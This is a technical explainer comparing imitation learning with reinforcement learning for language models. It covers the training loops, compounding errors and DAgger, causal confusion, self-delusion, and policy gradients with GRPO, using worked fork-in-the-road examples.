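# Learning by imitating human data and learning by optimising action in the world

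## Two ways to train a system that acts

Developers have two main ways to train a system that acts, whether the action is a move in a game, a turn of a steering wheel or the next word of a reply. In imitation learning, they record what people (or other competent demonstrators) did and train the system to give those actions high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts first, some procedure scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers use both methods for the large language models behind current chatbots and coding agents, first training them to predict a very large body of text and then training them further on scored tasks.

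The contrast is old, but *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by the prominent reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, states it in its sharpest recent form. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot, by itself, take a system past human level in many important fields. They expect "experience", meaning data an agent generates by interacting with its environment, to become the main source of improvement and eventually to dwarf the human data used today.

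### The two training loops

Both methods produce a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its next action given what it has seen. This rule is usually a probability distribution over possible actions. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as the attempt to approximate an expert's policy from a dataset of the expert's behaviour. In the simplest case, the dataset pairs each situation with the action the expert took in it. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list.

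In each step of imitation training, the model takes in a passage of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which in a large present-day model can have a quarter of a million entries. Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make that token slightly more likely next time. This process doesn't test whether the writer was right. The model's predictions also have no consequences, since the next passage in the dataset is the same whatever the model predicts. The model begins to act only when somebody runs it after training. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and predicts again.

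The reinforcement loop starts with a task and a way to score attempts at it. Each complete attempt, from the first action to the score, is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. There is no recorded right answer to compare the actions with, so training compares attempts with each other. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a fully open example. The largest model made between 8 and 128 rollouts of each task, depending on the kind of task. From each rollout's reward, the training procedure subtracted the average for that task's group of rollouts, then scaled the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. It raised the probability of tokens in above-average rollouts and lowered the probability of tokens in below-average ones. It discarded any group in which every rollout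 earned the same reward, because equal rewards give no basis for changing the probabilities.

The data in this second loop are on-policy, which means that the system in training has just produced them. As the policy changes, so do the attempts, and the mistakes in the data are the system's own. In practice, some data are slightly out of date because long tasks finish at different times. The K2 Team accepted rollouts from model versions up to five updates old and weighted them to correct for the gap.

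Each training step in imitation learning or reinforcement learning (RL) slightly changes the probabilities of certain tokens. Imitation raises the probabilities of tokens that someone else wrote. RL adjusts the probabilities of tokens the system produced itself, and the outcome determines the direction and size of the change.

### A fork in the road

Suppose an observer stands at a fork and records 100 travellers bound for the same town. Seventy take road A, which reaches the town half the time. Thirty take road B, which reaches it nine times in ten. The record lists only the road each traveller chose.

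A perfect imitator takes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its chance of arriving is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62.

The imitator therefore arrives 62% of the time, the same rate as the travellers. This is the intended result. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that an imitator is not generally supposed to outperform its expert, though they list methods that try. A system that tossed a coin at the fork would arrive 70% of the time, so training it to imitate the travellers would make it arrive less often. It would still improve on the only measure in the imitation loop, which is how closely its choices match theirs.

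The coin-tosser can also learn from reward on its own trips, without observing other travellers. It gets one point for arriving and none for getting lost. Over many trips, road A averages 0.5 points and road B averages 0.9. Each update moves some probability from A to B, until the system always takes B and arrives 90% of the time.

The imitator needed only the hundred recordings, and it could have learned from them after both roads had closed. The optimiser needed roads it could travel, a way to score arrivals, and many trips, some of which had to fail. One trip along each road is weak evidence, because half the time both trips end the same way, and one time in twenty A succeeds while B fails. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis report that RL usually requires thousands or millions of steps, and they list faster, cheaper training among the main advantages of imitation. The optimiser also had to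 try B, because if it had started from a policy that never took B, scoring its trips would never have shown that B was better. A copied policy that takes B three times in ten is a good enough starting point, and developers of language models begin RL from an imitator for much the same reason.

The gap between 62% and 90% measures only arrivals. Perhaps the seventy avoided B because it runs through a farmer's crops. The imitator would then copy most of their restraint without having their reason for it, while the optimiser would trample the crops on every trip because the score doesn't include damage to them.

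### What "optimising action" can mean

At the fork, optimising meant maximising a score that somebody outside the system kept and used during training. Afterwards, the system tends to take B, but nothing in the training required it to represent the town. If a flood closes B, this simple policy keeps choosing B until somebody resumes the training.

A system can also be trained to reach a stated goal. Its input then includes a destination ("the town", "the mill"), and it must choose actions that get it there. A system that does this well will switch to A when B floods. Either loop can train such a system. Developers can use recordings that note each traveller's destination, or let the system make its own trips and score whether it reached the place named.

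A third arrangement keeps internal variables within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature and an animal does with its body temperature and energy. Biologists call this homeostasis. What counts as a good action depends on the actor's own condition. A traveller with an empty flask takes the road that has a well, but may take another road if the flask is full. The traveller has no total to keep increasing, because the flask can only hold so much.

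The second and third arrangements can often be translated into the first. Silver and Sutton sketch a system in which a user asks for help getting fitter, and a learned function turns that request into a reward computed from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Their long list of possible reward signals includes hunger, profit and exam results. But the translation doesn't specify who scores the system or whether the system still receives the signal after training. Animals and trained language models differ most obviously on these two points.

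Silver and Sutton also define RL more broadly than most people who train language models. They count any algorithm that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error, even if it adapts within a single context and its parameters don't change. A trained model that runs some code, reads the error message and tries again would arguably qualify. RL usually means a kind of training in which rewards change the parameters.

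### The stages of a present language model

The companies with the strongest models describe their training in a few lines. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", and says crowd workers help with preference selection, among other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. One has to look at open models to learn the order of the steps and what happens in each, though closed models may differ in ways outsiders can't check.

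| Stage | What goes in | What supplies the signal | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of text | The token that came next | Imitation |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chosen prompts with model replies | The next token of the demonstrated reply | Imitation |
| RL from human preferences | Prompts, and the model's own replies | A score from a second model fitted to human choices | Reinforcement |
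| RL with verifiable rewards | Tasks, and the model's own attempts | An automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer | Reinforcement |

Pretraining is by far the broadest stage. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who has built several open models, gives the usual range as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a base model, which continues text. In Lambert's example, the prompt breaks off after "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might. A model with further training gives the name, adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

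Some of the text that models learn to imitate is now written by other models. The K2 Team, for example, produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text to pretrain its models. The training loop is the same whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Many developers now add a further stage of training by prediction, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one for NVIDIA's models. It used hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly whole code repositories and their histories, with records of agents at work making up 10 to 15% of the mixture. Those records include replies from tools, such as the output of a command, between the agent's own steps. The researchers left these replies out of the training target because they found that learning to predict them hurt later results. The K2 Team did the same during RL, training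 only on tokens the model itself had produced.

Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model by prediction, but on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour developers want. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives the same formula for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, except that fine-tuning counts only the tokens of the reply. The size of that set varies widely. Lambert puts the demonstrations behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, at about ten thousand, whereas the largest K2-Horizon model was fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens.

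RL from human preferences uses the second loop but keeps much of the first. In the classic method, as Lambert explains it, people compare two replies to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict which reply people will choose, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started as. The algorithm is RL, but Silver and Sutton class it with the era of human data because the score is a prediction of human judgement. A rater who approves a cake recipe has not tasted the cake, whereas they would count a report from someone who has eaten it as experience. They add in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of that experience is of people.

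RL with verifiable rewards drops the reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the response to every prompt in that model's RL data, so its developers didn't need to train a reward model, whose noise might swamp the signal. Elsewhere, "verifiable" is used more loosely. For tasks such as writing a report from a folder of files, the K2 Team had another language model grade the result against a list of criteria, so the reward again depended on a learned judge. The tasks have changed too. In Lambert's comparison of methods, RL with verifiable rewards involves only a prompt, a reply and a score, with no changing environment. That description fits mathematics problems better than the agentic training Lambert names as the trend of 2026, in which a model searches, runs commands and sees results that depend on its earlier actions.

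The order varies more than the table suggests. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) follows the textbook order of supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback, RL on reasoning and RL on agentic tasks. The K2 Team went directly from midtraining to RL, which it used to train five specialist versions of its largest model. It merged these into one model and only then fine-tuned on demonstrations to fix the remaining weaknesses. Some of those demonstrations came from rollouts on coding tasks, so rollouts can supply data for later imitation.

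All these stages change the same set of parameters, and nothing in a given habit shows which stage produced it. This raises the question of what each kind of learning can produce, including whether an imitator must stop at something like the travellers' 62%, and whether reward builds new abilities or mostly selects among those that imitation has already supplied. Another question is whether imitation alone can produce a system with goals. The people who wrote the text had aims, and predicting their writing well presumably requires some model of those aims, but a system that models an aim may not have that aim itself. Sutton, for one, denies that predicting text is a goal at all.

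## How predicting people turns into behaviour

### The imitation loss

Imitation training needs a number that measures how badly a policy predicts the recorded actions. The usual choice is

L = −E[log π(a | h)].

Here h is the history, which is everything available to the system so far, and a is the action the person took next. π(a | h) is the probability the policy gave to that action, and E is an average over the recordings. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Pretraining uses this loss with tokens as the actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for language models that learn to operate websites and software tools from an expert's recorded steps.

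The loss reaches its minimum when the policy matches the people. If people with history h choose action a with probability p(a | h), the average loss at that history is

H(p) + KL(p ‖ π).

H(p), the entropy of the human choices, measures how varied those choices are, and training can't change it. KL(p ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the human ones. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving the policy towards the human distribution, which includes good and bad choices as often as people make them.

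At the fork, where seventy of a hundred travellers took the worse road A, the numbers come out as follows.

| Policy | Probability of A | Average loss | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the travellers | 0.70 | 0.61 | 62% |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 70% |
| Almost always A | 0.99 | 1.39 | 50% |
| Almost always B | 0.01 | 3.23 | 90% |

The policy that arrives most often has by far the highest loss, because it gave a probability of 0.01 to something that seventy people did. The logarithm matters because a loss that only counted wrong guesses would be lowest for a system that always guessed A, the most common choice, and that system would arrive only half the time.

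The target depends on the history. If the recordings also showed each traveller's boots, and travellers with good boots mostly took B, then the best prediction for a traveller with good boots would give B most of the probability. Likewise, a language model at the minimum of the loss would continue a proof the way people continue proofs that are similarly careful or muddled.

### From predicting to acting

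A system with a low imitation loss is good at predicting what people do, but it acts only when a developer runs it and uses its predictions as actions. With a language model, this means adding the predicted next token to the text. The developer must also decide how to turn probabilities into a choice, which can change the results. At the fork, choosing a road at random in proportion to the probabilities reproduces the travellers' 62% arrival rate, while always choosing the most probable road lowers it to 50%.

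Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that animals have no simple mechanical way to turn predictions into behaviour. When a listener predicts the next word of a conversation, they predict a sound they will hear. Saying the word requires motor commands to the larynx, and the prediction can't simply be translated into those commands. Byrnes concludes that humans and animals do not and cannot do "true" imitative learning.

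That conclusion depends on a narrow sense of "imitation", since children do learn to speak by copying adults. But a child who copies a word has to discover which movements produce the sound, presumably by trying many times and listening to the results. Researchers who train robots face the same problem when they have only a video of someone pouring tea and no record of the muscle movements or motor commands behind it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this implicit imitation, in which the learner sees how the expert's situation changed and must infer which actions would produce those changes. Text doesn't pose this problem, because the reader sees the same symbols that the writer produced.

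Using a trained predictor to act doesn't change its parameters, but it does change what goes into the history. During training, every history came from the recordings. Once the system acts, its own actions enter the history and affect what happens next. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failed attempt may leave a robot in a physical state from which its original plan can't continue. The imitation loss didn't cover histories that include the system's own actions, so we can't infer from a low loss how the system will behave in them.

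### How small errors grow

Suppose an imitator errs in ε = 1% of the situations its expert meets, and a task takes T = 100 steps. If the imitator always returns to a familiar situation immediately after an error, each step has the same 1% chance of error, and the expected number of errors is Tε = 1.

Now suppose the system never recovers, so that every step from the first error onwards is bad. Step t is good only if the system has made no error up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99^t. Summing over t from 1 to 100, the expected number of bad steps is

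Σ (1 − 0.99^t) = 100 − 62.8 ≈ 37.

Both systems get the same test score on recorded data, but the gap between them in use grows with the length of the task. Over 10 steps, the system that always recovers takes 0.1 bad steps on average, and the one that never recovers takes about 0.5. Over 100 steps, the number of bad steps is ten times as high with recovery and about seventy times as high without it. Better prediction helps but doesn't remove the problem. With ε = 0.001, the system that never recovers still takes about 5 bad steps in 100, compared with 0.1 for the one that always does.

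Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if each step of a T-step task has a loss between 0 and 1, an imitator with error rate ε in the expert's situations has a total loss at most T²ε higher than the expert's. With the numbers above, this limit is 100, which is uninformative because the loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. The limit is more informative when errors are rare. The expected number of bad steps without recovery is then close to T²ε/2, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that number. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 29 mistakes for ε = 0.01 and T = 100. This is lower than the 37 expected without recovery because a second error can cancel the first.

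Most tasks allow some recovery from mistakes, but not full recovery. A driver who drifts can steer back, while a chess player who blunders away a queen usually can't undo it. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the imitator's error rate is ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. In the example, u = 5 gives a bound of 5.

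The difficulty is to get a low error rate in those situations, since the expert's recordings may not contain them. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
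4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps whichever policy did best on validation. This is still imitation, because the learner only supplies the situations and the target is always the expert's action. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof assumes unlimited samples in each round and a strongly convex loss function.

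Their experiments show how the extra situations help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps of a track floating in space, and a simple linear controller learned from the images and the person's steering. More laps from the person didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and included no examples of recovering from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the controller no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game. A controller trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and never had to jump from right beside one. DAgger added these situations to the data, and its best version travelled an average of 3,030 units in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

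The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the system read words letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only 26 of the 154 input features came from the previous guess, so errors had limited influence. Errors could have more influence when a language model is partway through a long answer, because most of its input may be its own text.

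DAgger's weakness is that it needs an expert to be available during training. Putting a human driver into a skid to record the correct response would be dangerous, and asking people to continue thousands of flawed model outputs would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that most language agents still train on fixed expert demonstrations. An agent trained this way to book flights sees successful bookings but never the error message that follows an invalid date.

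### When imitation avoids the growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study how far an imitator falls short of its expert after training on n recorded runs with the logarithmic loss. They find conditions under which this shortfall does not grow quadratically with the length of the task. The view that imitation from fixed recordings must scale badly with task length, which Ross and Bagnell's result encouraged, is therefore too strong. The finding is compatible with the arithmetic above, which took ε as given.

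The argument is about whole runs. When an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator and the expert pass through the same situations until the imitator first departs from what the expert would do. The chance that the imitator ever departs is therefore the same whether it is measured on the expert's runs or the imitator's, so the error doesn't have to grow in moving from one to the other. Minimising the logarithmic loss, added up over a run, fits the probability of the whole run. This keeps the chance of any departure below a limit that depends on the number of recordings and the number of policies to choose from, but not on the length of the run.

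Suppose that chance is 2%. Even if the imitator loses everything whenever it departs, it loses at most 2 steps in 100 on average, or 20 in 1,000. The loss grows in proportion to length and no faster. In full, the imitator's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the system can represent.

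The result needs several conditions:

- The system must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, a condition known as realizability.
- The same parameters must serve at every step, as they do in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. If each step had parameters of its own, log |Π| would grow with length and the quadratic growth could return.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's choices vary at random, the error falls with √n instead of n, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows with the square of the length.

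The penalty for random choices is smaller where no single action changes the outcome much. Under the same conditions, no method that consults the expert interactively, including DAgger, can improve on the result for every class of policies, though such a method can still do better in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a case in which the expert's first move is random and intricate but the correction on the second move is simple. DAgger can do well by learning only the correction, whereas an imitator with only recordings has to learn the first move well.

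Foster and colleagues' experiments matched the theory in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game Beamrider, where longer runs didn't widen the gap between imitator and expert. The gap did grow with length in a small language task that involved closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. The imitators in these experiments had the same architecture as their experts, which satisfies the realizability condition by design.

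Human writers don't fully satisfy this condition. They vary, and they act on things that never reach the page, such as a conversation the day before. Foster and colleagues note that when the system can't represent the expert exactly, the dependence on length can return under some measures of the shortfall. Their theorem removes a supposed barrier to learning long tasks by imitation, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained on human text will stay on course.

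### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

An imitator can also predict recordings well by relying on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking very well in the recordings, the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it can't prompt the network to start braking. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives better despite having less information.

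The expert's own previous action can mislead an imitator in the same way. If a driver brakes five times in 1,000 video frames, for 20 frames each time, the rule "do whatever the driver did in the last frame" is wrong only in the ten frames where braking starts or stops. Its error rate is 1%, the same as the imitator's in the earlier arithmetic. But a car controlled by this rule, starting with the brakes off, would never brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread in imitators whose input includes past observations.

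To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of several standard control tasks. In Atari games, they printed it as a small symbol on the screen. All the networks reached almost zero error on recordings held back from training, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the network given the extra symbol played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

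They also point to a driving study by Wang and others in the game GTA V. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it scored 145 against 269 on distance driven and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a great deal, and Wang and others didn't test why the extra information hurt. The result shows that a network with a better imitation loss can drive worse, and it is consistent with causal confusion but doesn't prove it.

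All the proposed solutions use something that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues train one network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, which gives them a policy for every guess about which inputs matter. They then choose among the guesses by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. They report that they need to ask the expert far fewer questions than DAgger does. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need no expert answers or rewards, but they must be able to choose the state in which the system starts. The copycat work needs no access to the environment because the researchers know beforehand which input is probably causing the problem.

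More recordings should help when the input includes the real cause of the expert's action. The ten frames in which the copying rule fails still add to the loss, and a network whose input includes the pedestrian can reduce that loss by using the information. Some of the misled networks did catch up once they had enough demonstrations. But if the input leaves out what the expert was reacting to, more recordings won't supply it.

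### Treating one's own output as evidence

In another version of the fork example, one of the two roads floods each day, with equal chances for A and B. The travellers hear at an inn which road is open, and nine times in ten they take it. The recordings give only the road each traveller chose and what the traveller met on it, so they leave out the news from the inn.

From these recordings, an imitator learns that people take A on half of all days, and that people who take A usually find it open:

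P(A open | a traveller took A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

As predictions about travellers, both are correct. Now the imitator acts. It has no news from the inn, so it effectively tosses a coin. If the coin picks A, "took A" enters the history, and the imitator gives a probability of 0.9 to A being open. But the coin had nothing to do with the flood, so the correct figure is

P(A open | the imitator took A) = 0.5.

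The mistake then distorts how the system uses real evidence. Suppose a farmer who is right 80% of the time reports that A is flooded. The probability that A is open should fall from 0.5 to 0.2, but an imitator that starts at 0.9 would lower it only to 0.69 and would probably carry on.

Further actions can make the imitator more overconfident without any new information. Suppose travellers can cross over to B farther along, and again nine in ten choose correctly, independently of their first choice. An imitator that has met no farmer stays on A with probability 0.82. If it stays, the probability it assigns to A being open, which was 0.5 before its first choice, rises from 0.9 to 0.988.

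In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call such errors delusions. The agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. This happens when a hidden factor, called a latent confounder, influenced both the recorded actions and what came after them. Here the hidden factor is the flood, which the travellers learned about at the inn.

Text is full of hidden factors like this. A doctor who writes that a scan shows a fracture has normally looked at the scan, but a language model can produce the same sentence with no scan in its input. The sentence then becomes part of the history and makes a treatment plan for a fracture the likely continuation. This could plausibly lead models to state made-up facts confidently, though they also get facts wrong in other ways.

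In principle, the remedy is to treat each chosen action as an intervention. The system then updates its estimate of the hidden factor on what the action brings about, but not on the choice itself. Ortega and colleagues point out that this requires a causal model, which recordings alone don't generally supply. They propose training the system's predictions of observations on what really happened, and its choice of actions on what an expert would have done at that point. At the fork, an expert who knew about the flood would watch the learner pick roads and tell it when to turn back. In those data, "took A" would come before a flood half the time, so it would no longer be false evidence about the flood. Reinforcement learning on a system's own attempts can also break the link between actions and the hidden factor, since the system chooses without the hidden information.

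Treating one's own actions as evidence does no harm when there is no hidden factor. Ortega and colleagues think the delusions it can otherwise cause may do little harm in many practical domains.

### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

Despite these failures, a system trained only on recordings may be able to learn how to find out what causes what, because recordings can contain experiments. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference, who argued in 2018 that a system which only optimises some property of observed data remains limited to associations. The paper presents evidence that this limit is less severe than he argued.

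They argue that an imitator can copy a procedure for investigating unfamiliar systems. For example, an expert might first change each variable in turn and watch the effects, then use the findings to reach a goal. The first stage is easy to copy because it is the same every time. Once the imitator has carried it out on a system it has never encountered, its own history contains the information it needs to choose well, though it still has to learn how to use such information.

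In the simplest experiment, random causal links connected five variables, A to E. The agent had five moves in which to set variables to high or low values and see what changed. It then had to make one named variable as large as possible. A transformer learned the task purely by imitating an expert. D never influenced E during training, even indirectly, but in the test, changing D was the main way to influence E.

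The imitating agent earned close to the maximum reward on these new structures. Simpler strategies could have earned some of that reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of four such strategies. One repeated the move that had produced the highest value of the target variable, and others relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched those of any simpler strategy. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen in training.

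Two controls show that the ability depended on the experimental phase and on varied training data. Reward dropped sharply when the researchers removed the experimental phase from both training and testing. It also dropped sharply, though less, when they replaced that phase with one in which the agent could only watch the variables change on their own. The agent coped less well with new causal structures when the researchers cut the number used in training from the main experiment's 1,277 to 428, and it did poorly with 195.

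Self-delusion doesn't spoil this result because the expert starts each episode knowing no more than the imitator. It makes its opening moves without regard to the causal links, then bases its later choice on results that appear in the history. The imitator therefore can't misread the copied actions as it could if they depended on private information. In the flooded fork example, the recordings would be of travellers who had heard nothing at the inn, walked down to look at the water and then chose a road.

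In another set of tasks, the agent received only images. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and in each episode one of these features, not revealed to the agent, determined which object earned a reward. The agent could use a wand to make an object unique in one feature, then pick it up to see whether it earned a reward. After three such trials, it had to choose without the wand among objects that were each unique in a different feature. Imitation again produced a strategy that worked on new combinations of features and on harder starting arrangements than those in training.

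The agent learned and generalised much more readily when it also learned during training to predict explanations, which were short sentences stating which feature had earned the reward. In a related task, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards alone could not show which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same held for colour and texture.

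The researchers then tried a text version on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. Its prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features were ever rewarded. The model succeeded in new episodes where the third feature was rewarded, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers picked the best of ten candidate prompts for each test, using episodes with the two familiar features, and the model chose from short lists of possible actions. They also found it important for the examples to show colour, shape and texture being tested in a fixed order. The result shows that a model trained only by prediction can carry an experimental strategy over to a new case, but it gives little reason to expect that such a model would start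 experimenting unless the prompt led it to.

Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that their causal structures were small and had no loops, that the range of possible experiments was narrow, and that they had matched the agents' inputs and outputs to the tasks. They also relied on records in which somebody intervened and the outcome was visible. Human text includes many such records, from scientific articles to accounts of debugging, and they still contain interventions even though a model reads them passively. But the researchers don't claim that learning from records works as well as learning by acting, and they accept that hidden factors remain a problem. They expect models trained further on their own actions to develop more robust strategies, partly because it is hard to learn from good examples alone, without having one's own mistakes corrected.

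## How learning from results works, and where it meets imitation

A model trained by RL learns from its own attempts, so its training data includes its mistakes from the start, whereas an imitator's data includes them only if a method such as DAgger adds them. RL then needs a rule for turning the score of an attempt into a change in the model's parameters.

### The policy gradient

Call a rollout τ and its reward R(τ). If the policy produces each rollout with probability π(τ), its average reward is

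J = Σ π(τ) · R(τ),

summed over all possible rollouts. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises J fastest. A given rollout earns the same reward whatever the parameters are, so only the probabilities change. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

∇J = Σ π(τ) · R(τ) · ∇log π(τ) = E[R · ∇log π(τ)].

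The probability of a rollout is a product: the probabilities of the system's actions times the probabilities of the world's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out of the gradient because the parameters don't affect them. Each action a, with history h, therefore contributes

E[R · ∇log π(a | h)].

This is the policy gradient. A developer can estimate it by running the system many times and averaging, without a model of the world or a formula for the score. That suits language models, since a test suite returns only pass or fail and has no gradient.

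Imitation training moves the parameters along E[∇log π(a | h)], averaged over people's actions. The policy gradient has the same form, but it averages over the system's own actions and multiplies each action's term by its result.

At the fork, where road A reaches the town half the time and road B nine times in ten, one parameter can describe the whole policy: the log-odds of taking B. Start with an exact copy of the travellers, who take B 30% of the time. For this policy, ∇log π is 0.7 for a trip along B and −0.3 for a trip along A. Imitation averages these over the travellers' choices:

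0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

The copy is already exact, so nothing moves. The policy gradient counts only the trips that arrived:

0.7 × 0.5 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.084.

The result is positive, so an update makes B more likely.

If every trip earned one point, the policy gradient would be zero too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to analyse a variant of SPIN, a method that trains a model to favour demonstrations over its own samples. The part of the update that comes from the model's own samples is a policy gradient with a constant reward, so it averages to zero and leaves ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

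### Baselines and the use of failures

Since equal rewards cancel out, a developer can subtract any constant from every reward without changing the average gradient. This constant is called a baseline, and it is usually close to the average reward. With the average at the fork, 0.62, as the baseline, a trip that arrives gets a weight of 0.38 and a trip that gets lost gets −0.62.

A baseline reduces noise. Without one, lost trips have no effect, and every lucky arrival along A makes A more likely. With one, each trip that gets lost on A makes B more likely. The average push is still 0.084, but its variance from trip to trip falls from 0.157 to 0.034, so the developer needs fewer than a quarter as many trips for an equally good estimate.

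Plain imitation has no equivalent of a negative weight, because it only raises the probability of what the recordings contain. But a negative weight gives less guidance than a positive one. It lowers the probability of what the system did and spreads that probability over everything else it might have done. At a fork there is only one alternative, but when a language model picks a bad token there may be a quarter of a million, and most of the freed probability goes to those that were already likely, whether or not they are good.

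### One score for a thousand tokens

A model may write thousands of tokens before a program checks its answer. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those tokens contributed to the reward. The formula above avoids the problem by giving every action in the rollout the full reward. A common refinement trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from each point onwards, so that each action gets credit for the change in expected reward that follows it. This takes a lot of memory and compute, because the critic may be as large as the model.

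Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that many developers of language models use, doesn't need a critic. It weights each response by its score minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation, as K2-Horizon's developers did. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the method. Every token in a response gets the response's weight divided by the response's length. Training clips the objective so that it stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value. The original objective also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model.

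The group average is the baseline. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the weights are 0.58 and −1.73, so a correct response gets a third of the weight it gets when only two are correct.

Giving all tokens equal credit is correct on average. A phrase that has no influence on the result appears in good and bad rollouts alike, so the updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel over many rollouts. However, the updates are noisy, and the noise grows with the number of irrelevant actions. Samineni and colleagues point to evidence that a few pivotal sentences in a chain of reasoning have the most influence on the final answer, so most tokens in a long rollout probably get credit or blame for a result they did little to affect.

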